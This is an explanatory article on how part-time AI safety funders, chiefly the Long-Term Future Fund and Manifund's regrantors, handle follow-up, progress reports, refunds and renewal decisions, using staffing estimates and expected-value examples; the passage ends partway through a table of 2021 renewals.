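# Grant follow-up and outcome evaluation by part-time AI safety grantmakers

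## Part-time AI safety funds and what follow-up means

AI safety is technical research and policy work that aims to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Much of its early money came in small grants from people who spent a few hours a week on grantmaking alongside another job. Two notable groups of these part-time grantmakers are the fund managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), who judged applications to a shared pool of donations from 2017 to 2026, and the regrantors of Manifund, a funding website, who each get a budget of other people's money to give away as they see fit.

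If a grant pays an independent researcher's living costs for six months, the funder is often the only other party with a reason to ask what came of it and some right to an answer. An employee has a manager or a doctoral student a supervisor who would probably notice if the work had stalled, but an independent researcher may have neither. A part-time funder has to fit follow-up around a main job and the next batch of applications. Knowing that a grant failed then helps a fund mainly if the fund makes fewer grants like it.

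### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) belonged to EA Funds, a group of four charitable funds that began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that promotes using evidence and reasoning to do good. Donors gave to the fund, and its managers chose the grants. By the LTFF's own count, about 40% of its money historically came from the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

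In December 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund had five managers, all volunteers. Part-time work was convenient, but it was also a deliberate choice. According to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the fund wanted to rely on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it wanted to support. Each application went to one manager, the principal investigator, who weighed its likely benefits, drawbacks and cost and gave it a score.

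The fund's managers voted on contested cases. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), a payout report (the fund's public list of one period's grants, sometimes with reasons), describes a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that maintains websites for newcomers to AI safety. The principal investigator strongly favoured the grant, and it passed even though two other managers who studied it in detail were not convinced that it met the fund's bar. The managers' rule of thumb was to lean towards funding when one of them was very excited and the rest were neutral, because they thought one enthusiast was more likely to spot an exceptional project than a committee in mild agreement.

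By 2023 even this much discussion had become unusual. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal (2023), the departing chair, wrote that only one manager looked at most applications, with the chair giving them a second look. She also wrote that managers generally gave the fund three to ten hours a week and came and went often. This matters for follow-up because the only person who knew the reasons for a grant could easily have left by the time it ended.

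In February 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund announced in its post *Major donation* that a gift had brought its available money to about $1.2 million, more than it had given away in its whole history. In 2020, by Bergal's figures, the fund received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. Bergal became chair in February 2021 and replaced the fund's three application rounds a year with a form that stayed open all year. Between March 2022 and March 2023, the fund received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million. Its grantmaking then fell to 141 grants worth $5.36 million in the eleven months to March 2024.

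Over its whole life, the LTFF made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, an average of about $42,000 each. In 2024 the median grant was about $33,000 and the mean about $40,000. These grants are small by foundation standards, and carefully evaluating one could cost a noticeable fraction of the grant itself.

Most of the money paid for people's time. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* (Linch, 2024) estimates that $1 million paid for roughly ten person-years, split between independent research and career changes. Linch is the online name of Linchuan Zhang, the payout report's main author. Many of the career changers came from MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to safety research with an experienced mentor. Usually more than two-thirds of each MATS cohort applied to the fund.

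The individual grants in the report by Zhang and colleagues give a better feel for the range:

- Joshua Clymer got $1,500 to rent computing power for a first technical project, a test of whether language models that learn to follow instructions in one setting still follow them in others.
- Logan Smith got a $40,000 stipend for six months of research, one of a series that had by then run for two years.
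- Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid got $40,000 to turn research that they had already published as blog posts into academic papers.
- Robert Miles got $121,575 for a year of YouTube videos and other public outreach on AI safety, of which $71,000 was a stipend and the rest went on contractors and other costs.

In the call for its first round of 2025, the Long-Term Future Fund also named event organisers and early-stage organisations among those it frequently funded. Some of these grants are easier to evaluate than others. Anyone can check whether a paper exists, but a career change may take years to show results. By then the person may have had an employer and several other funders, so it is hard to tell how much the first stipend contributed.

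EA Funds closed the LTFF in August 2026, explaining that AI safety had many more funders than in 2017, that the managers had other projects they thought more valuable, and that some of the grants they most wanted to make were legally awkward for CEA. About three-quarters of the remaining money, some $2.8 million, was to go to existing applicants and similar projects. The managers kept the final say over it and planned to give out most of it through Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform that one of them, Oliver Habryka, had started. The other quarter, about $0.9 million, was seed money for a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

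The successor has a full-time team and makes grants of similar size, typically between $10,000 and $150,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. EA Funds has promised quarterly reports on what it funds and why, with the first due before the end of 2026. EA Funds gave the fund a new name because it thought the LTFF's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. That seems right, so lessons from the LTFF's grants are partly about people who now make grants elsewhere. Some of them still do so part-time, through Lightcone Commons and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund.

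### Regranting through Manifund

In regranting, individuals called regrantors each choose grants alone, without a committee. Donors give money to Manifund, either for the programme as a whole or for a particular regrantor. Manifund checks that a grant is eligible before paying it and can veto any grant, though it strongly defers to the regrantor. The recipients are individuals, charities and sometimes companies. Regrantors may even fund their own projects, under closer scrutiny. When Manifund launched the scheme, it presented speed as a main attraction, because having one person responsible for a budget reduces overhead and gets applicants an answer sooner.

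Manifund's fundraising post *Regranting in 2026* describes regrantors as "part-time program officers", comparing them to the foundation employees who find and recommend grants. Manifund thinks many of its best regrantors have been employees of AI companies. The regranting programme has run every year since 2023 and had paid out $5.1 million by mid-2026, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*.

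Two features of Manifund's design matter for follow-up. First, Manifund publishes every grant with the regrantor's name, the recipient, the amount and the regrantor's written reasons, partly so that regrantors build a public track record. The LTFF was more private and let grantees ask for anonymity or for no public report. Second, Manifund tops up the budgets of regrantors who make good grants. This gives somebody a standing reason to judge past decisions, which a pooled fund with a fixed set of managers lacks. How much this helps depends on what "good" means. Manifund also writes of top-ups for regrantors who are making "exciting" grants, and a grant can be exciting when it is paid, long before it has produced anything.

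### Four questions about a finished grant

"Follow-up" covers any contact or checking after a funder has paid a grant, from skimming a grantee's email to commissioning a full evaluation. People use the word for at least four different inquiries:

- Did the grantee use the money as agreed? Receipts or a signed statement will usually settle this.
- Did the grantee do the work? For a paper, a dataset or an event, a few minutes of looking may be enough. For six months of reading and retraining it is harder.
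- Was the work valuable? This takes somebody who knows the subfield, and often a wait of a year or more to see whether anyone builds on the result.
- Was the decision to fund it sound? To answer this, a reviewer needs to know what the fund manager knew and expected at the time, so it helps a great deal if the manager wrote it down.

The answers can differ. Suppose a fund pays a researcher $40,000 for six months to test whether a known method of detecting when language models lie still works on larger models. The researcher spends the money on rent and computing time, as the grant agreement allows, runs all the planned experiments and posts a careful write-up. But the work is worth almost nothing, because a company's research team had published the same tests on even larger models two months earlier, and nobody ever uses the grantee's version.

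None of this settles whether the fund manager made a mistake, which depends on how easily they could have found out about the company's project. The decision may have been reasonable if the company had kept the project secret. But if one email to somebody in the subfield would have uncovered it, the decision was careless, and the fund has learned that this quick check is useful for next time.

In another version of the story, the researcher loses interest in the second month, tells nobody, and spends the rest of the grant building a free software tool that dozens of research groups adopt. The grant paid for work the agreement did not cover, and the promised experiments never happened, yet it produced far more than anyone had hoped. The manager may have decided to back a talented person whatever the project, or may just have been lucky. An evaluator could tell which only from a note written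 at the time of the grant.

A fund's decisions are also hard to judge because most of them are rejections. In the eleven months that Zhang and colleagues cover, the LTFF approved 159 of 825 applications, or about 19%. A fund that carefully followed up every grant would still learn nothing about its rejections, which could include some of its worst errors.

### Hits-based giving

Both the LTFF and Manifund followed the theory of hits-based giving, a term from Open Philanthropy. It holds that a funder should expect most grants to return little and rely on a few great successes to justify the whole. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, described a framework in which 90% of grants might have no impact while the rest do enough good to make the entire effort worthwhile. Wildeford sympathised with the approach but wanted somebody to count the hits, and offered $1,500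 towards a study. The theory is based on expected value. A one-in-ten chance of a result worth $1 million is worth $100,000 on average, so a $40,000 grant that buys such a chance is worthwhile even though it will fail nine times out of ten.

If this is the right way to fund early research, even twenty failed grants in a row are only weak evidence that the person who chose them has poor judgement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of one fund's grants are hits and 2.5% of another's, and that each grant succeeds or fails independently. The chance that twenty grants in a row contain no hit is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, for the better fund and $0.975^{20}$, or about 60%, for the worse one. Over 820 grants, the better fund should have about 41 hits and the worse one about 20, a gap that would be hard to attribute to luck. To make that comparison, someone would first have to go through the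 820 grants and decide what counts as a hit.

Manifund argues that because giving is hits-based, a few successes can prove the value of the whole programme. This can be true if one grant did more good than all the grants together cost, and that good would not have happened without the funder. But the argument is much less help to a fund that wants to know which kinds of grant to stop making, because a fund learns that mostly from the grants that failed.

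Hits-based giving also doesn't justify skipping simpler checks, such as whether the researcher did the work. A researcher who tried a promising idea that didn't work has produced about as little as one who never started, but a funder deciding whether to back either of them again would want to know the difference. The funder can usually find this out without estimating how much a success would have been worth.

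## How many hours a part-time fund can spend on follow-up

Even the simplest check on a grant involves sending an email, following up if the grantee doesn't answer, and perhaps spending an hour reviewing what they send back. The LTFF's managers published enough about their working hours for a rough estimate of how much time they had for this. The most useful figures come from the end of Bergal's time as chair, when the fund was receiving many applications.

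### The workload

The LTFF asked each manager for at least five hours a week. In a comment under *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal wrote that people worked less in practice. EA Funds had one full-time employee, Caleb Parikh, who also looked after other funds. During 2023 a second person, Linchuan Zhang, began to spend about 95% of the working week on EA Funds, but much of that time went to communications.

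Between 2020 and the year to March 2023, applications to the fund roughly quadrupled, while grants rose almost eightfold. The growth in grants matters more for follow-up because each grant is one more to check later.

The fund was already struggling to answer applicants. Bergal reported a median response time of 29 days from January 2022 to April 2023. The mean was 54 days, though she calculated it over the fund's whole history and called it very unstable. The gap suggests that a minority of applicants waited much longer than a month. Bergal blamed the growth in applications and the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors to AI safety. After the collapse, the fund received more applications and had less money to give, so each decision was harder.

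A month after Bergal's post, Linch, calebp (Parikh's online name) and colleagues (2023) took questions from the public in *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*. One commenter pointed out that the fund's website still promised an answer within eight weeks, and typically within four. The commenter had heard of applicants who sent several emails after the deadline and then waited weeks more to learn what was going on. Zhang accepted the criticism. Parikh thought it partly unfair, since other funders attracted similar complaints and the LTFF had recommended about $13 million across more than 300 grants in sixteen months with mostly part-time people. Another commenter, with a background in charity fundraising, guessed that about 80% of institutional funders took longer than two months.

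The LTFF may have been no slower than its peers, but a fund that is late with pending applications is unlikely to spend spare time following up on grants that have ended.

### What the hours allow

In the same thread Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, estimated that the fund made about 250 grants a year with the working time of around 1.5 full-time employees. If a full-time employee works 1,800 hours a year, the fund had about 2,700 hours. Dividing all of that time among the 878 applications from the year to March 2023 gives about 3.1 hours each, with nothing left over. Those three hours have to cover reading the application, contacting referees and the chair's second look, as well as a share of the time spent hiring managers, raising money and writing to donors.

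If the managers had spent four hours on each of that year's 263 grants after it ended, follow-up would have taken 1,052 hours, or 39% of the fund's total time. The time for each application would have dropped from 3.1 hours to about 1.9. The four hours might include half an hour to request and chase a report, two hours to read it and whatever else the grantee produced, an hour's call with somebody in the subfield, and half an hour to write a verdict.

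Habryka gave no breakdown of the 1.5 FTE, and the estimate could easily be far off. Habryka also made it after Zhang had gone nearly full-time, so the figure for the year to March 2023 may have been lower. For example, six managers who each work five hours a week for 45 weeks supply only 0.75 FTE in total, not counting Parikh's time. The table shows how the result changes with the assumed staffing, for 878 applications and 263 grants.

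| Staff time | Hours a year | Hours per application with no follow-up | Share of time for four hours of follow-up per grant | Share of time for one hour per grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 FTE | 1,800 | 2.1 | 58% | 15% |
| 1.5 FTE | 2,700 | 3.1 | 39% | 10% |
| 2.5 FTE | 4,500 | 5.1 | 23% | 6% |

The time spent per application also varies a lot, since many applications are easy to reject. If half of them took fifteen minutes each, the managers would have had nearly six hours for each of the others. The fund may therefore have been less rushed than the average suggests, but that time still went to applications rather than follow-up.

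The result depends even more on how many grants the managers check. Spending four hours on each of 26 grants, or one in ten, would have taken 104 hours, about 4% of the fund's hours for the year. The managers would have had seven minutes less for each application, which is very unlikely to have made their decisions noticeably worse. Spending half an hour on every grantee's report would have taken about 5% of the year's hours.

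More ambitious methods could take up nearly all of a part-time fund's hours. When the Long-Term Future Fund answered questions from donors in December 2020, one asked whether its managers forecast the outcomes of their grants. Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that a set of forecasts good enough to assess LessWrong's own performance usually took at least five to ten hours to write. At that rate, forecasts for 263 grants would take between 1,315 and 2,630 hours, and the upper figure would leave almost no time for deciding which grants to make. Others in the discussion suggested much quicker kinds of forecast, so this is an upper range for careful work.

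The fund therefore could not realistically have evaluated every grant carefully, but it could have evaluated a modest sample. The managers had reached much the same view by 2020. One of them wrote that most grants were too small to justify a detailed evaluation, and that the fund would probably evaluate only a small percentage, perhaps more as its capacity grew.

The 2020 figures suggest that the later increase in applications doesn't fully explain the lack of systematic follow-up. The fund made only 34 grants that year. Five managers working five hours a week for 45 weeks would have had 1,125 hours, so four hours of follow-up on every grant would have taken about 12% of their time. Yet apart from a 2019 plan to assess grantees who applied again, they did no systematic evaluation of finished grants. They looked back informally, mostly at grants that had been controversial or seemed to have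 gone especially well or badly. Evaluation was no more systematic by September 2023. Linch wrote that competent funders would have "careful retroactive evaluations", among other things, and that the LTFF and its peers were not that competent.

Some of the difficulty comes from the size of the grants. The LTFF's average grant in the year to March 2023 was about $35,000. Zhang guessed that Open Philanthropy's grants in the same fields were 10 to 20 times larger, so four hours on an LTFF grant is proportionate to 40 to 80 hours on an Open Philanthropy grant. A full-time funder of small grants would face the same problem, but the LTFF also made more grants per person. Habryka thought that one Open Philanthropy team made 350 to 450 grants a year with seven or eight full-time staff, or very roughly 50 each. On the same estimates, the LTFF made about 170 per full-time equivalent.

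The shortage of time for follow-up also affected which grants the fund made, and small one-off grants suited it. Habryka explained in 2020 that if a new organisation grew to a budget of $1 million a year, the managers could not evaluate its work well enough to justify funding even half of that. Another manager wanted closer engagement with about one applicant in ten. In around a third of those cases, the fund had rejected the applicant because it was not excited by the organisation's direction, though a more hands-on donor might have found it a good opportunity.

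### Why more hours would not have been enough

An LTFF manager with a free evening in 2023 might have to choose between reviewing an application and following up on a grant that finished in March. The applicant needs a decision to know whether to turn down a job offer, and will write again if the fund is late. The follow-up can wait a month or two without anyone complaining. The grantee has little reason to send a reminder, especially if the project failed.

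Bergal's move to year-round applications probably made this worse. With fixed rounds, managers could plan around one busy stretch per round and use the weeks in between to look at old grants. After the change, there was nearly always another application in the queue.

Reminders can help with this only up to a point. The fund already sent automatic notifications about application deadlines, but managers still missed the deadlines. In the question thread, Linch observed that ignoring one deadline makes it easier to ignore the next, and that the habit spreads through a group. An automatic reminder about a finished grant would probably be less effective, because no applicant is waiting for the answer.

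A manager who never got round to follow-up didn't have to explain this to a boss. Bergal wrote that the lack of formal management made it hard to count on people, starting with herself, for reliable hours. By the end, she felt she was half-heartedly managing a small team whose members hardly interacted. A chair in that position can ask a colleague to review last year's grants but can do little if the colleague doesn't.

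Part-time managers also have to decide each week whether to spend their next hour on the fund or on their main job. Zhang thought some of the LTFF's dysfunction came from Bergal's uncertainty about whether her work there was more valuable than her work at Open Philanthropy. This uncertainty puzzled Zhang, who thought the fifth hour of the week at the LTFF should be worth more than the fortieth at a much larger funder. If Bergal, the fund's chair, was unsure that even deciding on applications was worth her time, checking finished grants would have been harder still to justify.

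Staff turnover then removed the people who knew what a grant was for. Of the five managers in December 2020, Matt Wage, Helen Toner and Adam Gleave had left by August 2023, Bergal was about to leave, and only Habryka was staying. Evan Hubinger and Rebecca Kagan had joined as permanent managers and left in the meantime. Temporary staff added to the turnover. In May 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund had three regular managers and three guests.

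If the fund kept losing managers at the rate of that original group, about 40% would leave within eighteen months of making a grant. Eighteen months is a sensible time to judge a one-year project, since it leaves six months to see whether anybody uses the result. Five people are far too few for a reliable estimate, but guest managers must have left at a higher rate.

Most former managers stayed in the field, and a successor can still email them, but they aren't obliged to help and may remember a grant as better reasoned than it was. The fund kept scores, which in 2020 ran from −5 to +5, so a successor could see how keen the manager had been. But the successor couldn't tell from a score of 3 whether the manager expected a paper, a career change or just a small chance of something remarkable. Detailed public write-ups would have preserved some of the reasons, but Bergal had stopped requiring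 them.

Turnover takes up staff time as well as losing institutional memory. Bergal, the fund's chair, found that the time she spent on an application was roughly inversely proportional to how long its main evaluator had been at the fund. Each new manager therefore took up some of her time, and she was the person best placed to organise follow-up.

### Part-time and full-time staff

Bergal thought the LTFF's structure didn't suit its workload, partly because the fund was run by people fitting grantmaking around other jobs. She suggested, among other changes, more managers, a full-time chair, a return to fixed rounds, and turning the fund into a collection of independent regrantors. In a comment on the post, Kagan went further and argued for managers with more time and less expertise. According to Kagan, managers had very little time, little training or guidance, and a fair amount of power,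 so they relied on their personal networks and on other people's impressions of applicants. Kagan also said that people the managers already knew were much more likely to get money.

Managers also get news of grantees through personal networks, without setting aside time for follow-up. A manager may hear over lunch that one grantee has joined an AI company and that another has given up on research. Part-time managers may learn most of what they know about old grants this way. But the news is mainly about people the managers already know, and it often comes from the grantee's friends. The fund would learn least about grantees who were strangers to its managers, and those are the grants on which it most needs to test its judgement.

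Bergal was less keen than Kagan on giving up expertise. When a weaker manager summarised an application, she couldn't tell how far to trust the summary and felt she had to read the whole application herself. A junior employee's summary of six months of technical research could cause the same problem. But a junior employee can do the many parts of follow-up that don't need that kind of judgement, such as chasing late reports, checking whether a paper exists and asking grantees what they are doing now.

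SoGive, a small charity-research organisation, had tried something similar when choosing its grants. Junior staff attended calls with applicants and wrote up notes, mid-level staff reviewed the applications, and experts came in at key moments. Sanjay, a commenter who described the programme, said that experts rarely revived an application that a junior wanted to reject. Parikh doubted that the method would scale to the LTFF, since SoGive had handled only about 26 applicants and $300,000. The objection seems fair for about a thousand applications a year, but a follow-up sample of 26 finished grants would involve about as many cases as SoGive handled.

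Parikh argued for part-time grantmakers in EA Funds' closing announcement for the LTFF in August 2026. Full-time grantmakers, Parikh wrote, spend relatively little time in contact with technical work or with the reality of building an organisation. They rarely have deep knowledge of an area without many years of prior experience, and their past commitments make it hard to change direction quickly. For these reasons, the LTFF had preferred people who mostly did the work themselves.

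The argument is strongest when somebody has to judge whether research was valuable. A researcher who works every day on detecting deception in language models may know at once that nobody has built on a grantee's method, while a full-time generalist would have to ask around. But the specialist can only judge work that somebody has collected for them. Parikh conceded that small grants benefit greatly from "focused, dedicated capacity", and collecting reports needs that kind of capacity. If full-time grantmakers do tend to get stuck in their past commitments, that tendency is also a reason for them to examine closely how old grants turned out.

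Having full-time staff doesn't guarantee time for follow-up either. Julian Hazell, who spent two and a half years as a full-time grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that about a third of that time went on things other than grantmaking. Hazell's list of these includes advising grantees, writing strategy memos, hiring and making introductions, but not evaluating finished grants. Some evaluation may happen when a grantee asks for more money, but Hazell also saw promising proposals wait too long or get rejected because the team lacked the staff to assess them.

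Luke Muehlhauser, who leads a team at Coefficient Giving, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) that the organisation had learned from more than a decade of watching what its grants did or didn't achieve, and that it had private information about grantees that only a funder gets. He was recruiting, but an organisation with long-serving staff plausibly does retain more knowledge of its past grants than the LTFF could. In the comments, though, he wrote that some grantees the team thought well of were waiting for a renewal or expansion because nobody had time to investigate them. Each new grantmaker was likely to move more than $30 million in the first year. With that much money waiting, each hour a grantmaker spends on an old grant delays a lot of other funding, whether or not they work full-time.

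The Transformative AI Fund plans to rely on full-time staff. EA Funds hired Lowe Lundin to run it and was recruiting a full-time programme officer, who would spend over 80% of their time on grantmaking. If both spend 80% of an 1,800-hour year on grantmaking, the fund will have 2,880 hours, only slightly more than Habryka estimated the LTFF had. With 878 applications a year, it would have 3.3 hours for each.

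The new fund should find follow-up much easier in its first year. Its seed money of about $1 million would pay for some 20 grants of $50,000, and four hours of follow-up on each would take only 80 hours. But the fund hopes to raise several times as much, and the LTFF's experience suggests that follow-up is easy to put off as a fund grows. The more important difference is that Lundin is an employee, and Loïc Watine, the director of EA Funds, can ask why something hasn't been done. The fund has also promised to include some assessment of impact in its regular reports, which gives follow-up a deadline of sorts, although it could keep that promise by estimating what new grants might achieve, without checking old ones.

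In the 2020 discussion, Jonas Vollmer, then head of EA Funds, suggested pairing one or more full-time employees with a committee of part-time grantmakers. This seems especially well suited to follow-up. The employee could keep each manager's notes, chase the reports and choose which grants to examine, and the specialists would only have to judge work in their own subfields. Judging 26 grants a year at two hours each would take the whole committee 52 hours, or one hour a week between them.

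## Progress reports, refunds and renewal decisions

The LTFF had a routine for following up its grants that took little of the managers' time. An EA Funds manager described it in 2024, in reply to questions about a $100,000 grant for a video game that had produced little. Each grantee signed an agreement that set out the purpose of the grant, the uses it ruled out, the records to keep, how the fund would monitor the work, and when the fund could demand its money back. The grantee then sent a progress report every six months. The fund was also experimenting with office hours, when current grantees could talk to a manager about anything, and some used the calls to describe their progress and get feedback.

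### Progress reports

In December 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund told donors that progress reports were part of CEA's due diligence and documented how grantees had spent the money. By 2024 its manager also considered them useful for deciding on later grants to the same person. The Animal Welfare Fund, also part of EA Funds, used a form with about ten questions. Grantees filled it in every six months and at the end of the project, so an eighteen-month project produced three reports.

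This timetable suits long projects better than six-month stipends, where the first report arrives when the money has run out. Since the fund promised an answer within eight weeks, a grantee who wanted a second stipend without risking a gap in income would have to reapply by the end of the fourth month. The managers would have only four months of work to judge, and would probably decide before the first progress report was due.

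Grantees write their own progress reports, often while hoping for more money, so a manager shouldn't rely on these reports alone. They are still a useful guide to which papers, posts or code to look at. A missing report is also a warning sign, but it only helps if someone notices that the report is missing.

### Clawback and voluntary refunds

Clawback means recovering money the funder has already paid. The manager was comfortable with it when a grantee had spent the money on something other than the agreed purpose. The agreements often also allowed it for unsatisfactory progress, but the manager was nervous about using that clause unless both sides had clearly defined satisfactory progress in advance.

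Suppose a researcher promises ten experiments on a method for detecting lies in language models, but stops after four because the results show that the method is hopeless. Stopping was the right decision. If the fund demanded a refund, its other grantees would have a reason to finish their planned experiments even when the results no longer justified them. They would also have a strong reason to hide bad news in their progress reports if reporting it could mean repaying $20,000 that they had already spent on rent.

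A commenter in the same discussion suggested judging effort instead. If a $100,000 grant led to no finished product, the commenter wanted to see that the grantee had put in roughly 0.4 to 0.5 years of full-time work, and would otherwise consider the money misused. The manager thought this made sense, believed the video game's developer had put in the promised hours, and would have been much more inclined to claw back the money otherwise. Effort is easier to define than progress, but it is hard to verify when a grantee works alone at home, so the fund would mostly have to trust the grantee's own records.

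Some grantees returned money without being asked. According to the manager, grantees often got in touch about returning funds or using them for something else when they felt they had underperformed or wanted to stop early. This is encouraging and costs the fund almost nothing. But the manager gave no figures for the amount returned, and the grantees who volunteer a refund are probably the ones the fund least needs to check.

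Refunds work more smoothly when they depend on a plain fact, such as whether another funder has made a grant, than when someone has to judge the quality of the research. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), a payout report on 27 grants, describes a $200,000 grant to David Krueger's new AI safety lab at the University of Cambridge. The fund's managers expected the Survival and Flourishing Fund to want to support the lab too, and arranged for the first $120,000 of any such grant to come back to the Long-Term Future Fund.

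### Staged payments

If a fund pays in stages, it can hold back money instead of recovering it later. In the same round, Josh Jacobson asked for $106,000 for a year to research practical ways of making people more productive and safer, such as improving air quality or preparing for earthquakes. The committee, with members from four funders, thought this was a relatively large sum for a project that might not succeed in the longer term. It approved $53,000 at the start and another $53,000 after six months if his progress report was satisfactory. The LTFF and Open Philanthropy each agreed to cover half.

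The LTFF had staged payments before, but the 2024 description suggests that this was uncommon. The manager was discussing possible criteria with several applicants at the time, and warned that working them out could easily double the time needed to evaluate an application. In the May 2021 report, Ozzie Gooen, a guest manager, guessed that a typical $20,000 project took about ten hours to evaluate properly. Doubling that would add about ten hours, more than a four-hour review after the grant ended. Even five extra hours for each of the 263 grants in the year to March 2023 would have taken about half of the fund's estimated working time.

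Money was also plentiful when the fund approved the video game grant in July 2022, so deciding quickly must have seemed more important than saving half of a doubtful grant. The manager thought the fund would probably have paid a similar grant in stages in 2024, if it had made one at all.

Jacobson's grant suggests an easier method. The committee seems to have used the word "satisfactory" without a detailed list of targets. That standard is too vague to justify taking money back, but it may be good enough for deciding whether to send more, because the grantee hasn't spent that money yet. However, a researcher who leaves a job for a year's work has only six months of secure income under this arrangement, and may choose tasks that will look good at the halfway point.

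### Habryka's plan to check grants at reapplication

When the fund announced its April 2019 grants, a commenter asked whether it had a plan for follow-up and what success would look like for each grant. Oliver Habryka replied that he would like to do follow-ups, but that solid ones needed continuous engagement, which would be quite a burden on any of the current managers. He suggested that the fund might employ somebody half-time to follow up with grantees, do research and help with write-ups, though he hadn't thought it through. Meanwhile, he planned to look closely at past grants when grantees reapplied.

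The plan for the half-time job seems not to have progressed. At about 900 hours a year, the job would have provided more than enough time for a four-hour check of every grant the fund made in 2020, and nearly enough to do the same for grants made in the year to March 2023.

Habryka gave two reasons for waiting to evaluate grants until people reapplied. He expected many grantees to reapply, which would give good coverage, and he thought that he and others would evaluate better with "real stakes" attached. The second reason seems right, because a manager about to approve or refuse $40,000 can use the evaluation that week, and the applicant is waiting for a decision. This also solves much of the problem of managers putting off follow-up to process applications, because the follow-up is part of an application.

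The coverage is more doubtful. In the Long-Term Future Fund's December 2020 discussion with donors, Adam Gleave, another manager, said he expected most grants not to be renewals, because many paid for one-off projects or career changes. The two expectations don't strictly conflict. If half of 100 first-time grantees reapply and the fund accepts 30 of them, renewals make up only 23% of its 130 grants, but the fund has still learned nothing about the 50 people who didn't reapply.

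Grantees who reapply could be very different from those who don't. Suppose half of a fund's grants went well. If 60% of the successful grantees reapply and only 20% of the unsuccessful ones do, three-quarters of the returning applicants will have done well, and the fund's grants will look more successful than they were. The opposite can also happen, because a successful career changer may have found a job and not need a second stipend. If only 20% of the successful grantees and 40% of the unsuccessful ones reapply, just a third of the returning applicants will have done well. A fund that sees only reapplications can't tell which of these is happening, so it can't use them to estimate how its grants turned out overall.

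This matters a lot for deciding whether to keep funding a type of grant, such as stipends for people moving into AI safety from another field, but less for deciding whether to fund a particular person again, which was Habryka's main use for the information. The fund most needs to hear about the people who tried the move and went back to their old careers, and they have no reason to apply again.

The plan also leaves the judgement to the people who originally backed the grant. In the May 2021 report, managers recused themselves from votes that involved close colleagues or collaborators, but having recommended somebody before didn't count as a conflict. Habryka had backed Alexander Turner, David Manheim and AI Safety Camp in earlier rounds, and he wrote the reports on all three again. He had the advantage of knowing what he had hoped the earlier grants would achieve, but people find it hard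 to conclude that their own recommendation was a mistake.

### What a check before renewal is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much checking a project before renewal might be worth. A researcher asks for a $40,000 renewal. If the project is good, another six months will produce work worth $80,000 to the fund, and if not, it will produce nothing. The manager thinks there is a 60% chance that the project is good.

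Renewing without reviewing the work gains $0.6 \times \$80{,}000 - \$40{,}000 = \$8{,}000$ on average. Suppose a manager can spend a few hours reading the researcher's work and reach the right verdict 80% of the time, whether the project is good or bad. If the fund renews only when the verdict is favourable, it renews a good project in 48% of cases, gaining $40,000, and a bad one in 8% of cases, losing $40,000. In the rest it spends nothing. The average gain is $0.48 \times \$40{,}000 - 0.08 \times \$40{,}000 = \$16{,}000$, twice the gain from renewing without a review.

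The check is therefore worth $8,000. If it takes four hours, it is worth doing unless the manager's time is worth more than $2,000 an hour. Gleave wrote in the May 2021 report that he would be very excited to buy an extra hour of a typical junior AI safety researcher's time for $50, and would lean against it at $200. An experienced manager's time is worth more than that, but probably not $2,000 an hour.

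The manager could also spend those four hours on a new application, where careful reading is valuable for the same reason. But a first-time applicant may offer only a plan and some references, while a returning one has months of work on the same subject to examine, so the manager should usually learn more from an hour spent on a renewal.

The result depends heavily on how sure the manager already is that the project is good. The table changes only this initial probability and keeps the same costs and 80% accuracy.

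| Chance that the project is good | Average gain without a check | Average gain with a check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $0 (refuse) | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| 50% | $0 (either choice) | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| 60% | $8,000 (renew) | $16,000 | $8,000 |
| 70% | $16,000 (renew) | $20,000 | $4,000 |
| 80% | $24,000 (renew) | $24,000 | $0 |
| 90% | $32,000 (renew) | $32,000 | $0 |

If a manager is already 90% confident that a project is good, it remains more likely good than bad even after an unfavourable verdict, so a sensible manager would renew the grant regardless of the check. With these costs, a check is useful only if it is more reliable than the manager's existing opinion. It is therefore reasonable to skip the check for a researcher whom everybody already rates highly, provided that their confidence rests on evidence and not just on liking the person.

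Hits-based giving doesn't weaken the case for checking much. Suppose instead that the renewal has a 6% chance of being worth $800,000 and is otherwise worthless. Renewing without a check still gains $8,000 on average, and the check would raise this to about $29,000. A grantmaker is unlikely to recognise 80% of rare successes from a few hours of reading. But if they recognised only half, and still caught 80% of the failures, the average gain would be about $15,000.

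A good renewal decision can justify a first grant that wouldn't be worth its cost alone. If an initial $40,000 stipend produces work worth $30,000 on average, it loses $10,000. A subsequent renewal decision worth $16,000 would put the pair of grants $6,000 ahead, while a blind renewal worth $8,000 would leave the pair $2,000 behind. Gleave made a similar point in 2020, saying that the bar for renewals tended to be higher because the fund was willing to back projects that would probably fail, but would not want to renew a grant that clearly wasn't working.

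### Renewals the fund granted

In 2020 the fund told donors that it would evaluate a grantee's past work in detail before renewing a grant. Gleave added that the grantee had to be making strong progress and that working independently had to remain their best option. His two examples from the latest round were Robert Miles, who makes AI safety videos, and Joe Collman. The fund had first supported both in 2019.

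At least five of the 27 grants in the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 payout report went to people or projects that the fund had supported before. Together, these five received about $317,000, or 19% of the total.

| Grantee | Amount | Earlier grants | What the manager described checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp, a programme for newcomers to research | $85,000 | At least two | Survey of some past participants, and talks with alumni |
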